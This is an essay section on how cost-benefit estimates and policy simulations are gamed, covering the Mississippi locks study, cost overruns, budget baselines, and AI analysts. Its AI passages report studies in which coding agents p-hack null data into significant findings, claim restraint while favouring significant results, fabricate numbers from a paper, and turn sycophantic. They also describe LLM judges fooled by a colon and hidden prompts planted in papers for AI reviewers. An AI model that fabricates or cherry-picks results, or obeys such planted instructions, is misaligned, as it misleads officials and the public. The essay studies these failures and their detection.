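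Supporters have a reasonable case for some kind of cap. Regulations make private firms spend money that never appears in the federal budget, and agencies rarely review old rules unless pressed. A fixed limit could make an agency look for the most protection it can get for a given cost, which is the problem RAND's economists set themselves in the 1950s. But that requires measuring the benefits, as RAND's economists did, and the EPA has stopped assigning dollar values to some of the largest ones.

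### What a simulator reports

Software that simulates a bill has a fixed list of outputs, and anything missing from the list affects the result in the same way as the EPA's blank. A microsimulation of the €1,200 child benefit can estimate the benefit's cost and show which families gain. It won't show that a mother had to discuss her separation with a stranger at a counter to qualify, unless somebody has found a way to put that in the data.

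In their policy search, Barnett and colleagues score measures to counter political manipulation only on perceived harm, cost and public support. Some of these measures could restrict legitimate speech, but that would lower their scores only if members of the public had rated them lower because of it. An unpopular minority's freedom to speak could therefore count for very little.

The record of cost-benefit review suggests that officials will focus mostly on the outcomes the simulator reports, particularly when they can revise a bill and rerun it within minutes. Each revision improves those outcomes, but nothing in the process protects the ones left out. A drafter could add a constraint, such as a rule that no version may remove a right to appeal, and the search would then reject any bill that broke it. This is closer to Kelman's view of duties than putting a price on the right would be, but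 a person has to think of the constraint first.

### Whose opinions a model reflects

Simulations with language-model agents appear to solve part of this problem, because the agents can generate objections to a policy in words. These objections are useful only if real people in the simulated positions would raise them.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people, and represented people over 65 poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. Those models are now old, and the direction of the bias may have changed since.

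In a 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared models' answers with those of about 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Models asked to speak as members of a group often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members, and their answers varied less than real people's did. They attribute the first fault to training text, which often describes a group from outside because writers seldom state their own identity, and the second to training that rewards the most likely answer.

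The loss of variety can mislead lawmakers. Suppose two-thirds of eligible parents would apply for the child benefit, and the rest wouldn't because they distrust the office, can't read the form or fear questions about their immigration status. If every simulated parent gives the most likely answer, all of them apply. The simulation then shows the minister full take-up and leaves out the third of families with the most to say about the form.

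Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript to simulate that person. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Their accuracy also differed less between groups than that of agents given only demographic labels. But to use this method, a government would have to interview people, including those who avoid its offices.

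Models may also weigh outcomes in ways that nobody chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred their trade-offs from the answers. GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently depending on the country people came from. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that preferences measured this way can shift with small changes in question format, so the inferred values may not be stable enough to call a value system. Unstable values are hardly more reassuring to a ministry than stable ones that nobody chose. OMB's weights were controversial, but they were published in a circular, so anybody could recalculate the result with a different elasticity.

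### Could AI bring unpriced effects into view?

Some omissions happened because analysis was expensive, and AI should reduce those. In a microsimulation, adding distributional weights takes one more line of code, so a legislature could ask for weighted and unweighted totals with every bill. Small organisations could also estimate what an agency left blank, which has usually required an institution the size of Resources for the Future.

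A model can also read every public comment, and a single comment sometimes describes an effect that no official had considered. A tool that sorts comments into support and opposition, like the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, will record that a wheelchair user opposes a rule but may lose the reason. If the tool were instead told to list every harm that the official analysis doesn't mention, it could put that comment at the top. Researchers could test such a tool by giving it old regulatory analyses whose omissions critics later pointed out, and counting how many of those omissions it finds by itself.

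The EPA's decision limits how much to expect from this. The agency had the software, the data and decades of practice, and it still stopped assigning dollar values to soot and ozone. Making analysis easier doesn't fix an omission that officials have chosen. Even when they are willing to consider an effect, they give it less weight if it is described in words than if it is part of a dollar total, and an effect that a model adds to the analysis will still have no number.

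## How estimates were gamed

An official who wants a particular answer can get it by changing one number that few people understand, without leaving anything out of the analysis. Some of the best evidence comes from the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal levees, harbours and river locks. The Corps has used cost-benefit analysis since the 1930s, and for much of that time it has had opponents with the money to check its calculations.

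Historian Theodore Porter's *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes how people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' numbers on its authority alone. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to contest them. Porter's *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007) presents standard rules of calculation as an answer to such distrust. These rules make it harder for an agency to favour one project over another, but they can't fix every input, so an official who needs a different result looks for an input they leave open.

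### One parameter on the Mississippi

In 1993 the Corps began to study whether to spend about $1 billion lengthening locks on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Donald Sweeney, a Corps economist, led the economic analysis until 1998. By then the team had found that the construction would cost far more than it was worth, and the Corps removed Sweeney from the post. In February 2000 Sweeney told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, that officials had manipulated the analysis to get a positive result.

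Much of the dispute concerned a parameter called N. The National Research Council's *The Navigation Feasibility Study* (2001) gives the formula:

Q = Q₀ × [(R − y) / (R − W₀)]ᴺ

Q is the tonnage that barges will carry in a future year, and Q₀ is what they would carry if the barge rate stayed at its 1994 level, W₀. The forecast barge rate is y, and R is the rate for the next-best way of shipping the goods. N determines how quickly shippers leave the river as the barge rate rises.

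Suppose, using invented prices, that the barge rate was $12 a ton in 1994, the alternative costs $20, and queues at the locks push the barge rate up to $14. Then 56% of the tonnage stays on the river if N is 2, and 87% stays if N is 0.5. The lower value makes longer locks look more valuable because it puts more barges in the queue that the locks would shorten. Nobody can observe N directly, and a legislator who reads only the final benefit figure can't tell that it depends on N.

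The Army's inspector general found that Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the Corps's Rock Island district, had ordered the use of a specific value of N. According to Reggie McLeod, who edits a magazine about the river, investigators said that Mudd knew the value was mathematically flawed and that the Corps's economists had advised against it. Mudd rejected the findings in a rebuttal posted by PEER, a group that represents government environmental staff. He complained of misinformation, hearsay and a failure to check testimony against the written record.

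The inspector general also looked for motives beyond those of one officer. *Army Corps of Engineers* (Carter, 2001), a report by Congress's research service, quotes the explanation that districts "were dependent upon project funds to maintain their staffs". A district that found a project not worth building had less work for its engineers. The Corps's leaders also aimed to increase the civil works budget by 20% by 2005. Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) reported "strong indications" that a bias towards large construction projects might extend throughout the agency. The Associated Press's *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data* (2000) noted that some employees told investigators they had no confidence in the integrity of the agency's studies.

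But the inspector general did not find blatant fraud, and the Corps's supporters said officials had been fixing a flawed study. They were right about the flaws. The National Research Council found that the Corps's models got even the direction of grain exports wrong between 1995 and 2000. The Corps had also assumed that each port would keep its historic share of exports, and had largely ignored cheaper ways to relieve congestion, such as managing traffic better. Big River reports that even Sweeney's team had forecast more than five times the growth in barge traffic that occurred from 1992 to 1999, so the honest version of the study was poor too. Officials can defend almost any value for a parameter that nobody has measured well, which makes a weak model useful to someone who wants a particular result.

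After the exposure, a review by the National Academies, which PEER quoted, concluded that the project's economic feasibility had "not been demonstrated". Congress still authorised seven longer locks in 2007.

One scandal can't show how often the Corps adjusted its figures. Its chief told the Senate in 2001 that only 16 of every 100 preliminary studies ended in construction, so most proposals failed at some stage. *The Political Economy of Pork*, a statistical study of proposed Corps projects, found that pork-barrel politics imposed significant costs, but that efficiency and fairness also played prominent roles in the choice of projects.

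### Lying, optimism and selection

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion in 20 countries. It used the estimates available at the time of the decision to build, because later and better estimates could not have informed that decision. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

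"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" argues that honest mistakes would include both overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as forecasters learned from them. The great majority of the errors were underestimates, and the paper found no improvement over 70 years. Low estimates help to get projects approved, and the penalties for a bad estimate are small. The paper concludes that the best explanation is deliberate misstatement, which it calls lying, though it does not claim final proof.

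The most direct evidence of lying comes from interviews by Martin Wachs, a transport planner, with people who had worked on American transit projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted it built. Some people defended low estimates as a way to save public money, arguing that contractors spend whatever the budget allows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that a false estimate can also lead a government to build the wrong project, which wastes much more.

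Optimism is a serious rival explanation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject it because they think a whole profession would not keep deceiving itself for 70 years. Their argument assumes that people learn well from experience, which is doubtful when a large project takes a decade and the person who made the estimate has usually moved on. Psychologists have found that people keep underestimating how long tasks will take even when they remember being late before. Flyvbjerg's own later work gives optimism a larger role.

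Selection can produce the same pattern without lying or optimism, as Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013. Suppose a government considers three rail lines that would all cost the same, and honest forecasters are as likely to guess too high as too low. The government builds the line with the lowest estimate. That line runs over budget unless all three guesses were too high, which happens one time in eight. So 87.5% of the lines it builds will run over budget, close to the 86% in the real sample. If estimates were typically off by about a quarter of the cost, the average overrun would also be near 28%. The forecasters have no bias to correct, because their estimates are right on average across all the proposals, including those that nobody builds.

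Real governments rarely choose among identical projects by cost alone, so the close match is partly luck. But the example shows that one-sided errors are weaker evidence of lying than they seem. The smaller overruns on roads also fit both lying and selection. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that US states have less reason to understate road costs because they get much of the money by formula, but less competition also means less selection. It would be hard to choose between the explanations without Wachs's interviews, which covered few projects and which Wachs considered mostly circumstantial evidence. All three explanations probably contributed.

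### Two scores for one tax law

Legislators can also change a result openly by changing what they compare the bill with. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* gives two final Congressional Budget Office scores of the tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025. In one, the office estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, and in the other that it would reduce them by $366 billion.

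The difference of almost $3.8 trillion comes from the baseline. A 2017 tax law had cut individual income taxes only until the end of 2025. Under a "current law" baseline, taxes would have risen in 2026, so extending the cuts loses revenue. A "current policy" baseline assumes that the cuts would have continued anyway, so extending them costs nothing. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter about the Senate's version, attributes the adjustments for this assumption to the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, not to the budget office. That version was estimated to increase deficits by $3.3 trillion under the current law baseline and to save $507.6 billion under the current policy baseline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025).

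Measuring a bill against current law shows how it changes the law as written, while measuring it against current policy shows how it changes what people pay now. Either can be reasonable, but Congress can game the estimates by switching between them. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and the official score covers ten years. Congress first enacts the cut for five years, at a score of $500 billion. Just before the cut expires, Congress makes it permanent. The extension scores $1,000 billion under current law and nothing under current policy. If Congress uses current law for the first bill and current policy for the second, the scores total $500 billion, but the first fifteen years of the tax cut cost $1,500 billion.

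Senate rules also encourage expiry dates. Certain budget bills can pass by a simple majority only if they don't add to deficits after the scoring period, and both the 2001 and 2017 tax cuts used expiry dates to comply. Supporters of the current-policy baseline said the usual method was the distorted one. In a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, White House budget director Russell Vought accused fiscal watchdogs of misleading the public by not assuming that current tax law would continue. The budget office does assume that many large spending programs will continue past their expiry dates, so the complaint that it treats tax cuts differently has some merit. But the 2025 law also contains new temporary tax breaks, including exemptions for tips and overtime pay that end in 2028. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimates that making such breaks permanent would add another $1.5 trillion.

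The time window affects an estimate even if nobody changes the baseline. In the House's version of OBBBA, nearly three-quarters of the officially estimated increase in deficits, excluding interest, came in the first four and a quarter years, because the costs came early and the savings late. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates $3 Trillion of Debt from House-Passed OBBBA* put the added debt at $3.0 trillion as written and $5.0 trillion if Congress made the temporary parts permanent. For the final law, the committee's *Final OBBBA Score Confirms Long Road to Fiscal Recovery* put it at $4.1 trillion as written and $5.5 trillion with the temporary parts made permanent.

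Unlike the colonel's, these manipulations were done in public. Newspapers printed both scores, and the law still passed. Publishing an assumption lets people dispute it but doesn't stop a majority from using it.

### Splitting and timing

An official who expects a proposal to fail review can try to avoid the review. Transport planners call one way of doing this "salami tactics". The promoter first leaves out safety work or a difficult stretch of ground, then adds each piece once the project is hard to cancel.

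Regulators have a similar opportunity to game the threshold of $100 million a year. The invented factory rule costs $1,000 million in its first year, far above the threshold. If the agency let factories install the equipment over eleven years, the cost would be about $91 million a year, and the rule might escape the fuller analysis of alternatives. The delay would also leave some workers unprotected for up to a decade. OIRA could still call the rule significant for other reasons, so this approach would work best on rules that nobody at the White House was watching.

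The law professor Jennifer Nou described many such strategies in a 2013 article. Agencies can choose a different legal form for a policy, time their submissions, or vary the quality of the cost-benefit analysis to make review harder for the White House. The article explains agencies' incentives better than it measures their behaviour. A rule with estimated costs of $95 million may be one that an agency shrank to avoid review, one whose costs it understated, or simply a rule that costs $95 million. An unusually large number of rules just below the review threshold, with few just above it, would be better evidence of gaming.

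In 2019 Nou and Edward Stiglitz found that agencies had increasingly combined multiple subjects in single rules over two decades. A requirement to repeal several old rules for each new one gives agencies another reason to do so. Under Trump's ten-for-one order, an agency gains by putting all its new requirements into one rule and splitting its repeals among ten rules, and an AI drafting tool could do the splitting in an afternoon.

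The evidence on timing is stronger, but it concerns the White House more than the agencies. In a 2013 report for a federal advisory body, Curtis Copeland found that OIRA's reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Senior staff at several agencies said that officials had held back costly or controversial rules until after the 2012 election. If they were right, OIRA delayed rules so that voters would not see them before the election.

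### Analysis after the decision

In the cases so far, somebody wanted to influence a decision, but often the decision had already been made. Richard Williams, a former Food and Drug Administration economist, interviewed economists at federal health and safety agencies for a 2008 paper. They described analyses that began after managers had chosen an option, and pressure to make the results support that choice. A presentation to the National Academies about the Corps quotes a similar view, that cost and benefit measurements have little influence except when they "legitimize previously developed positions".

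Economists may exaggerate how much others ignore them, and interviews with people willing to complain don't show how common the practice is. A 1997 book edited by Richard Morgenstern examined twelve analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency and found that each had improved the rule in some way, even where the analysis did not determine the main choice. An analysis that starts late can still reveal a cheaper deadline or a sensible exemption, but it is much less likely to reveal that the agency should have done something else.

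AI drafting makes it more tempting for agencies to decide first and write the analysis afterward. When an analysis took six months, an official who wanted to decide in the autumn had to order it in the spring, before knowing the answer. If a model can produce the analysis in twenty minutes, the official has no practical reason to order it before deciding. Readers will also find it harder to tell that the agency wrote its reasons after the decision.

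### The best of 100 drafts

A ministry that can easily simulate many bills faces the problem that the three rail lines illustrated, even if everyone there is honest. Suppose it has a model write several drafts of a bill, each with a true net benefit of zero, and simulates each one. Each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $100 million, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −$100 million and +$100 million. The ministry sends the minister the draft with the highest estimate.

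| Drafts simulated | Average estimate for the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 3 | +$85 million |
| 10 | +$154 million |
| 100 | +$251 million |
| 1,000 | +$324 million |
| 10,000 | +$385 million |

Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high, because a draft is more likely to rank first if its error is large and positive. An analyst in 1966 who compared three alternatives would have had a mild version of this problem. With 100 drafts, the minister receives a worthless bill that appears to gain $251 million. Simulating thousands more drafts adds relatively little to the overestimate, so most of it comes from the first few dozen.

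Correlation between the errors shrinks the effect. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average estimate for the best of n drafts becomes

σ × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and mₙ is the figure for independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, which is 2.51 for 100 drafts. At a correlation of 0.5, the $251 million falls to $177 million, and at 0.9 it falls to $79 million. Suppose all 100 drafts require the same factory equipment and differ only in their penalties. If the ministry has overestimated how many deaths the equipment prevents, it has overestimated the benefit of every draft by about the same amount, and picking the best one adds little further error. The common mistake remains in full, of course, and comparing the drafts won't reveal it. Drafts that rely on separate evidence, such as a tax, a ban and a subsidy, have more independent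 errors. So do simulations with language-model agents that give a different answer on each run, though averaging many runs of each draft reduces that part of the error.

Searching widely can also find better bills. If the drafts' true net benefits and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of $100 million, the draft with the highest estimate out of 100 will have, on average, an estimate of $355 million and a true value of $177 million. That is half the estimate, but still much better than a draft chosen at random. It would be a mistake to report the $355 million without saying that 99 other drafts existed. An independent estimate of the winning draft, using new data, would remove the bias from selection, whereas running the same simulation again would reproduce it.

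These figures come from random errors alone. A search program will also exploit any systematic weakness in how it scores the drafts. If staff ask for the version of a tax cut with the lowest ten-year cost, the program may propose an expiry date or move the expensive provisions to year eleven. The draft would then use the methods of the 2001 and 2017 tax laws without anybody intending to mislead.

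### Asking an AI analyst for a result

*Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents behave when they can choose among many analyses. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich gave four of the strongest agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. For comparison, running 15 independent tests on such data and reporting the best would produce a significant result about 54% of the time.

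The agents had been asked for a compelling finding, which encouraged this behaviour, but ministers ask for compelling findings too. Agents sometimes corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not fix the problem because they had also used the data to choose which analyses to try. In a test on real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna wrote that it was restraining its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given data from a well-known minimum-wage study, consistently chose the same specification. An office can't assume that an agent's good behaviour on one dataset will carry over to another.

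*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, analysed whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. 73 human teams had already studied this question with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with an instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of the neutral runs and 18 of the instructed runs, although its estimates hardly changed. In many of the instructed runs, it did not state in advance what evidence would count as support, and then concluded that the evidence was supportive. Codex supported the hypothesis in 3 neutral runs and only 5 instructed runs.

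In another version, the same researchers told the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. Claude Code's supportive conclusions rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, changes small enough to be due to chance. A belief written into the prompt may therefore matter less than an instruction to find support for it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, with nearly 5,000 runs on three questions. Telling agents to expect a positive or a negative answer made a modest difference, but replacing a sceptical instruction with one that openly encouraged a search for supporting results raised the share of supportive conclusions by 34 to 66 percentage points.

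Bertran and colleagues had another model audit every run. It rejected a third of all runs and more than half of those with instructions to seek confirmation, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions among the analyses it approved. Many of the choices that produced a favourable answer were defensible individually, and an auditor who looks at a single defensible analysis has no grounds to reject it.

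*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes tests in which agents correctly judged that an analysis was impossible with the data they had. After a prompt nudged them towards the published result, they filled the gaps with numbers from the paper and produced plausible but false output. Their average accuracy across all tasks stayed level or rose, so a ministry that monitored only average accuracy would have missed the fabrication.

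Researchers often call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that the word covers behaviour ranging from excessive praise to agreement with false claims, which makes results hard to compare. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, whose classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality. Neither source gives a rate for budget analysis. The experiments with explicit instructions are more relevant to a ministry, because the person using the model there usually has a bill to defend.

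In a simulation built from language-model agents, the prompt is another input to adjust. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, warn that a researcher can tune prompts and settings until the desired result appears. An official could reword the description of a simulated parent until enough parents applied for the child benefit. Like the N-value, the wording would be an obscure choice with a large effect. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers fix their method before a new model is released and then run it on that model, so that they can't tune the method to it.

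### Loopholes and automated scorers

People will also game the law after it passes, and language models can help them. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, assembled 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes, two of which came from flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax law. For each one, the researchers gave models the relevant law, a taxpayer's situation and a goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 answers would work, and 7 of Claude 3.5's.

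One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer joins an investment fund with other people, and the fund makes two opposite bets, so that one gains what the other loses. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns, say, 90% of the fund, which gives the taxpayer $90 of a $100 loss. The others then put in enough money to cut the taxpayer's share to 10%, and the fund sells the winning bet. The taxpayer reports only $10 of the gain, and so has a net deduction of $80 from two bets that lost nothing overall. Selling both in the same tax year avoids a rule that Congress wrote to stop such arrangements.

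The models were worse at recognising schemes that failed. The researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that it could not work, and Claude 4 still called 20 of the 36 viable. A drafter who asked that model whether a clause closed a loophole would have had reason to distrust the answer. These models are one or two years old. Current ones are much stronger, and probably find more workable schemes and check them more accurately.

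When an office uses a model to score text, writers can also exploit the model. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that some models used as judges would mark an answer correct when it contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The same year, the newspaper Nikkei found research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A lobbyist could try similar tricks on software that sorts public comments, or learn which phrases raise a bill's forecast chance of passing.

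The hidden instructions in research papers were real, but no comparable case from a legislature is publicly known, and none of the experiments with agents involved a bill before parliament. The public record doesn't show whether any ministry has simulated 100 drafts and published only the best, but it does show that people in government used the older forms of gaming when they had a motive and an adjustable input. AI supplies many more adjustable inputs and makes trying them much easier. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote 651 evaluations of public programs with no human guidance.

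### Using the same tools to expose gaming

Being able to run many analyses quickly also helps the people who check them. An AI agent, unlike an economist, can start again with no memory of what it did, so Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many parts of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis. If it picks that analysis twice as often when the result looks good, a reported p-value of 0.04 becomes about 0.08 and is no longer significant. In their simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings down to near 5%.

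The method requires the original prompt, the data and the same model. It also requires that the user did not change the prompt after seeing results. A ministry that rewords its request each time it reruns a simulation violates this condition. The correction would then account for the agent's choices but not the official's, which may well be the larger problem.

An opposition party that has the data can run its own analyses without the ministry's cooperation. It could have agents analyse a bill in several hundred defensible ways and publish the whole range of results, as Bertran and colleagues suggest researchers do. If the ministry's figure is at the very top of that range, the ministry should explain why. This would have worked well on the locks study, where one parameter made so much difference, but it would have added little to the argument over the 2025 tax law, since the budget office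 had already published both answers.

Drafters can look for loopholes before taxpayers do. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their schemes to researchers at the US tax agency and published only five. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype in which simulated taxpayers try many sequences of transactions under a coded version of the law. Unusually profitable sequences point to possible loopholes. The prototype found one in a test case, but the language models of the time were not good enough at turning legal text into code. In Estonia, an outsider's AI tool found the flaw in the gambling tax that officials had missed, though nobody had put it there on purpose.

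A government has an advantage here because it can fix a bill before anyone uses it, while taxpayers have to wait for the final text. But this helps only if the government wants to fix the bill. The people who put expiry dates into the 2017 tax law knew exactly how the dates affected the score, so Congress would have learned nothing new from a tool that pointed them out.

AI may also remove a check on officials. The Corps needed economists to produce its figures, and one of them refused to change the results and went to the authorities. An official whose AI agent won't support the preferred conclusion can reword the request or switch to another model, as the difference between Codex and Claude Code suggests. Under the US Department of Transportation's policy, staff may then let the record of the first attempt be deleted after seven days.

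## How accurate the forecasts were and who could check them

The economist who objected to the locks study could point to a particular parameter. Other errors show up only after a law or rule takes effect and somebody compares the estimate with what happened. American agencies have published cost-benefit estimates for more than forty years, but researchers have made this comparison for only a few dozen rules.

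### Costs that came in below the forecast

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared official cost estimates for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with later studies of the same rules. They searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed follow-up. For several rules, they couldn't find the detailed evidence that some experts thought existed.

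The three researchers called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's error range or within 25% of its single estimate. By this standard, agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated it for 2 and were accurate for 5. There was too little evidence to judge the other 6. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), the journal version by the same researchers, covers 28 rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for 3.

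Railways and bridges show the opposite pattern and usually cost more than estimated. Harrington and his co-authors suggest that the difference lies in who objects to a low estimate. Firms that have to pay for a regulation complain loudly if the agency understates their costs, but a public works agency and its contractors both want a larger project, so they have little reason to complain.

Firms also find cheaper ways to comply than the agency expected. In 1986, when American officials estimated the cost of phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a. A few years later, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. Agencies find it hard to include such changes in their estimates because they often have to show that firms can meet a rule with existing technology.

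But some costs were lower than forecast because some companies didn't comply, which also reduced the benefits. If only 60% of factories obey the invented equipment rule, it costs $600 million instead of $1,000 million, so the forecast was two-thirds too high. The rule also prevents only 60% of the expected deaths, and its net benefit at a 3% discount rate falls from $190 million to $114 million. Incomplete compliance was the main reason the industry spent far less than forecast on a 1976 coke oven rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The researchers found that EPA and OSHA overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution reduced about as often as they underestimated it.

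Averaging these errors can make unbiased forecasts look biased. If an agency forecasts $100 million for each of two rules, and one costs $50 million and the other $150 million, its total forecast is right. But the ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. A reader could wrongly conclude that the agency overestimates costs by a third.

### Benefits that did not arrive

Agencies did worse at forecasting benefits. OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* covers 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996. Staff included every rule with both an agency forecast and a later academic or government study that they could find in the literature or through public comments and peer review. Agencies had overestimated the benefits of 19 rules and underestimated those of 2. Another 18 forecasts were accurate, but 12 of these were for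 pesticide bans. OMB counted the reduction in pesticide use as the benefit of a ban, so those forecasts could hardly be wrong. Excluding them, agencies overestimated benefits in 19 of 27 cases.

The cost estimates in OMB's sample were too high for 16 rules and too low for 12, and the difference came entirely from a study of efficiency standards for household appliances. OMB thought the inflated benefit estimates fitted the economic prediction that organisations produce information favourable to what they want to do. Harrington and his co-authors had rejected the related idea that agencies understate costs out of self-interest. Both could be right, because firms know their own costs and can expose a low estimate, but they know little more than the agency about how many deaths a rule will prevent. An agency would therefore be less likely to be caught if it overstated benefits than if it understated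 costs.

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reported on newer case studies from Resources for the Future. The organisation first tried to examine whole classes of rules, so that nobody could pick the interesting ones, but the data weren't good enough. It then chose most of the cases through two competitions for research proposals. Its 34 comparisons across 24 regulations showed a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but there were also large underestimates. In 2013, the price of the credits that fuel companies use to comply with a biofuel rule exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. The last row of the table shows the Cato Institute's count of the project's results for benefits.

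| Sample and measure | Too high | About right | Too low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost of 25 rules | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| OMB, cost of 47 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| OMB, benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| OMB, ratio of benefits to costs | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| Morgenstern's cases, 22 benefit estimates | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

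The ratio is the most disputed row. OMB found that agencies overstated it more often than they understated it, whereas Harrington and his co-authors found errors in both directions about equally often. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of rules. OMB left out nine cases because the forecast didn't come from a US federal agency, and in seven of those the forecast ratio was too low. The two teams also interpreted the evidence on two rules differently. After EPA banned the weedkiller dinoseb, it let peanut farmers use a cheaper substitute. The Harrington team took this as a sign that EPA had overestimated the cost of the ban. OMB replied that the substitute worked less well and that nobody had counted the lost crops.

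The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favours stronger regulation, accused OMB of giving a misleading account of the debate and cited evidence that agencies routinely overestimate costs. OMB replied that most of this evidence came from reviews of studies already in its sample. Hahn, Litan and Malik, who are usually more sympathetic to OMB's approach, also wanted OMB to explain the weaknesses of after-the-fact studies.

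How much these errors matter depends on how far a rule's benefits exceed its costs. In 1983 the US traffic safety agency required a third brake light on cars. It overestimated the benefits by a factor of eight and underestimated the cost by a factor of two, but the light was still very good value. The factory rule has no such margin. If its benefits turned out 20% below the forecast, OMB would still classify the forecast as accurate, but the expected net benefit of $190 million would become a net cost of $48 million.

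### Why so few rules were tested

OMB had reviewed more than 1,100 major rules since 1980. Its 47 cases were less than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period it covered, and some large departments, such as Interior, had none. Sixteen years later, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on peer-reviewed studies of what 13 significant EPA rules had actually cost.

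No general law requires agencies to check their forecasts, and they have little reason to volunteer, because a follow-up takes money from new rules and may embarrass the agency. Firms often treat their costs as confidential. Academics therefore do most of the follow-up studies, and they tend to choose rules that have good data or promise a publishable result. Rules that used market incentives, such as tradable permits, were a tiny part of all regulation but made up eight of the 25 rules in the Harrington sample, because permit prices are public and economists like studying such rules. Agencies overestimated costs for at least seven of those eight, so the sample may exaggerate agencies' usual tendency to overestimate costs.

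Many analyses also contained too little to test. About 400 of the major rules since 1980 imposed costs on firms or on state and local governments, and agencies estimated any costs or benefits in dollars for only about half of these. In a 2000 article, Robert Hahn and colleagues examined the analyses for 48 major health, safety and environmental rules from 1996 to 1999. Agencies had calculated net benefits for 29% of the rules and quantified the costs and benefits of alternatives for 31%. Hahn and Patrick Dudley later examined 74 EPA analyses from three administrations and found that more than 70% gave no figure for net benefits.

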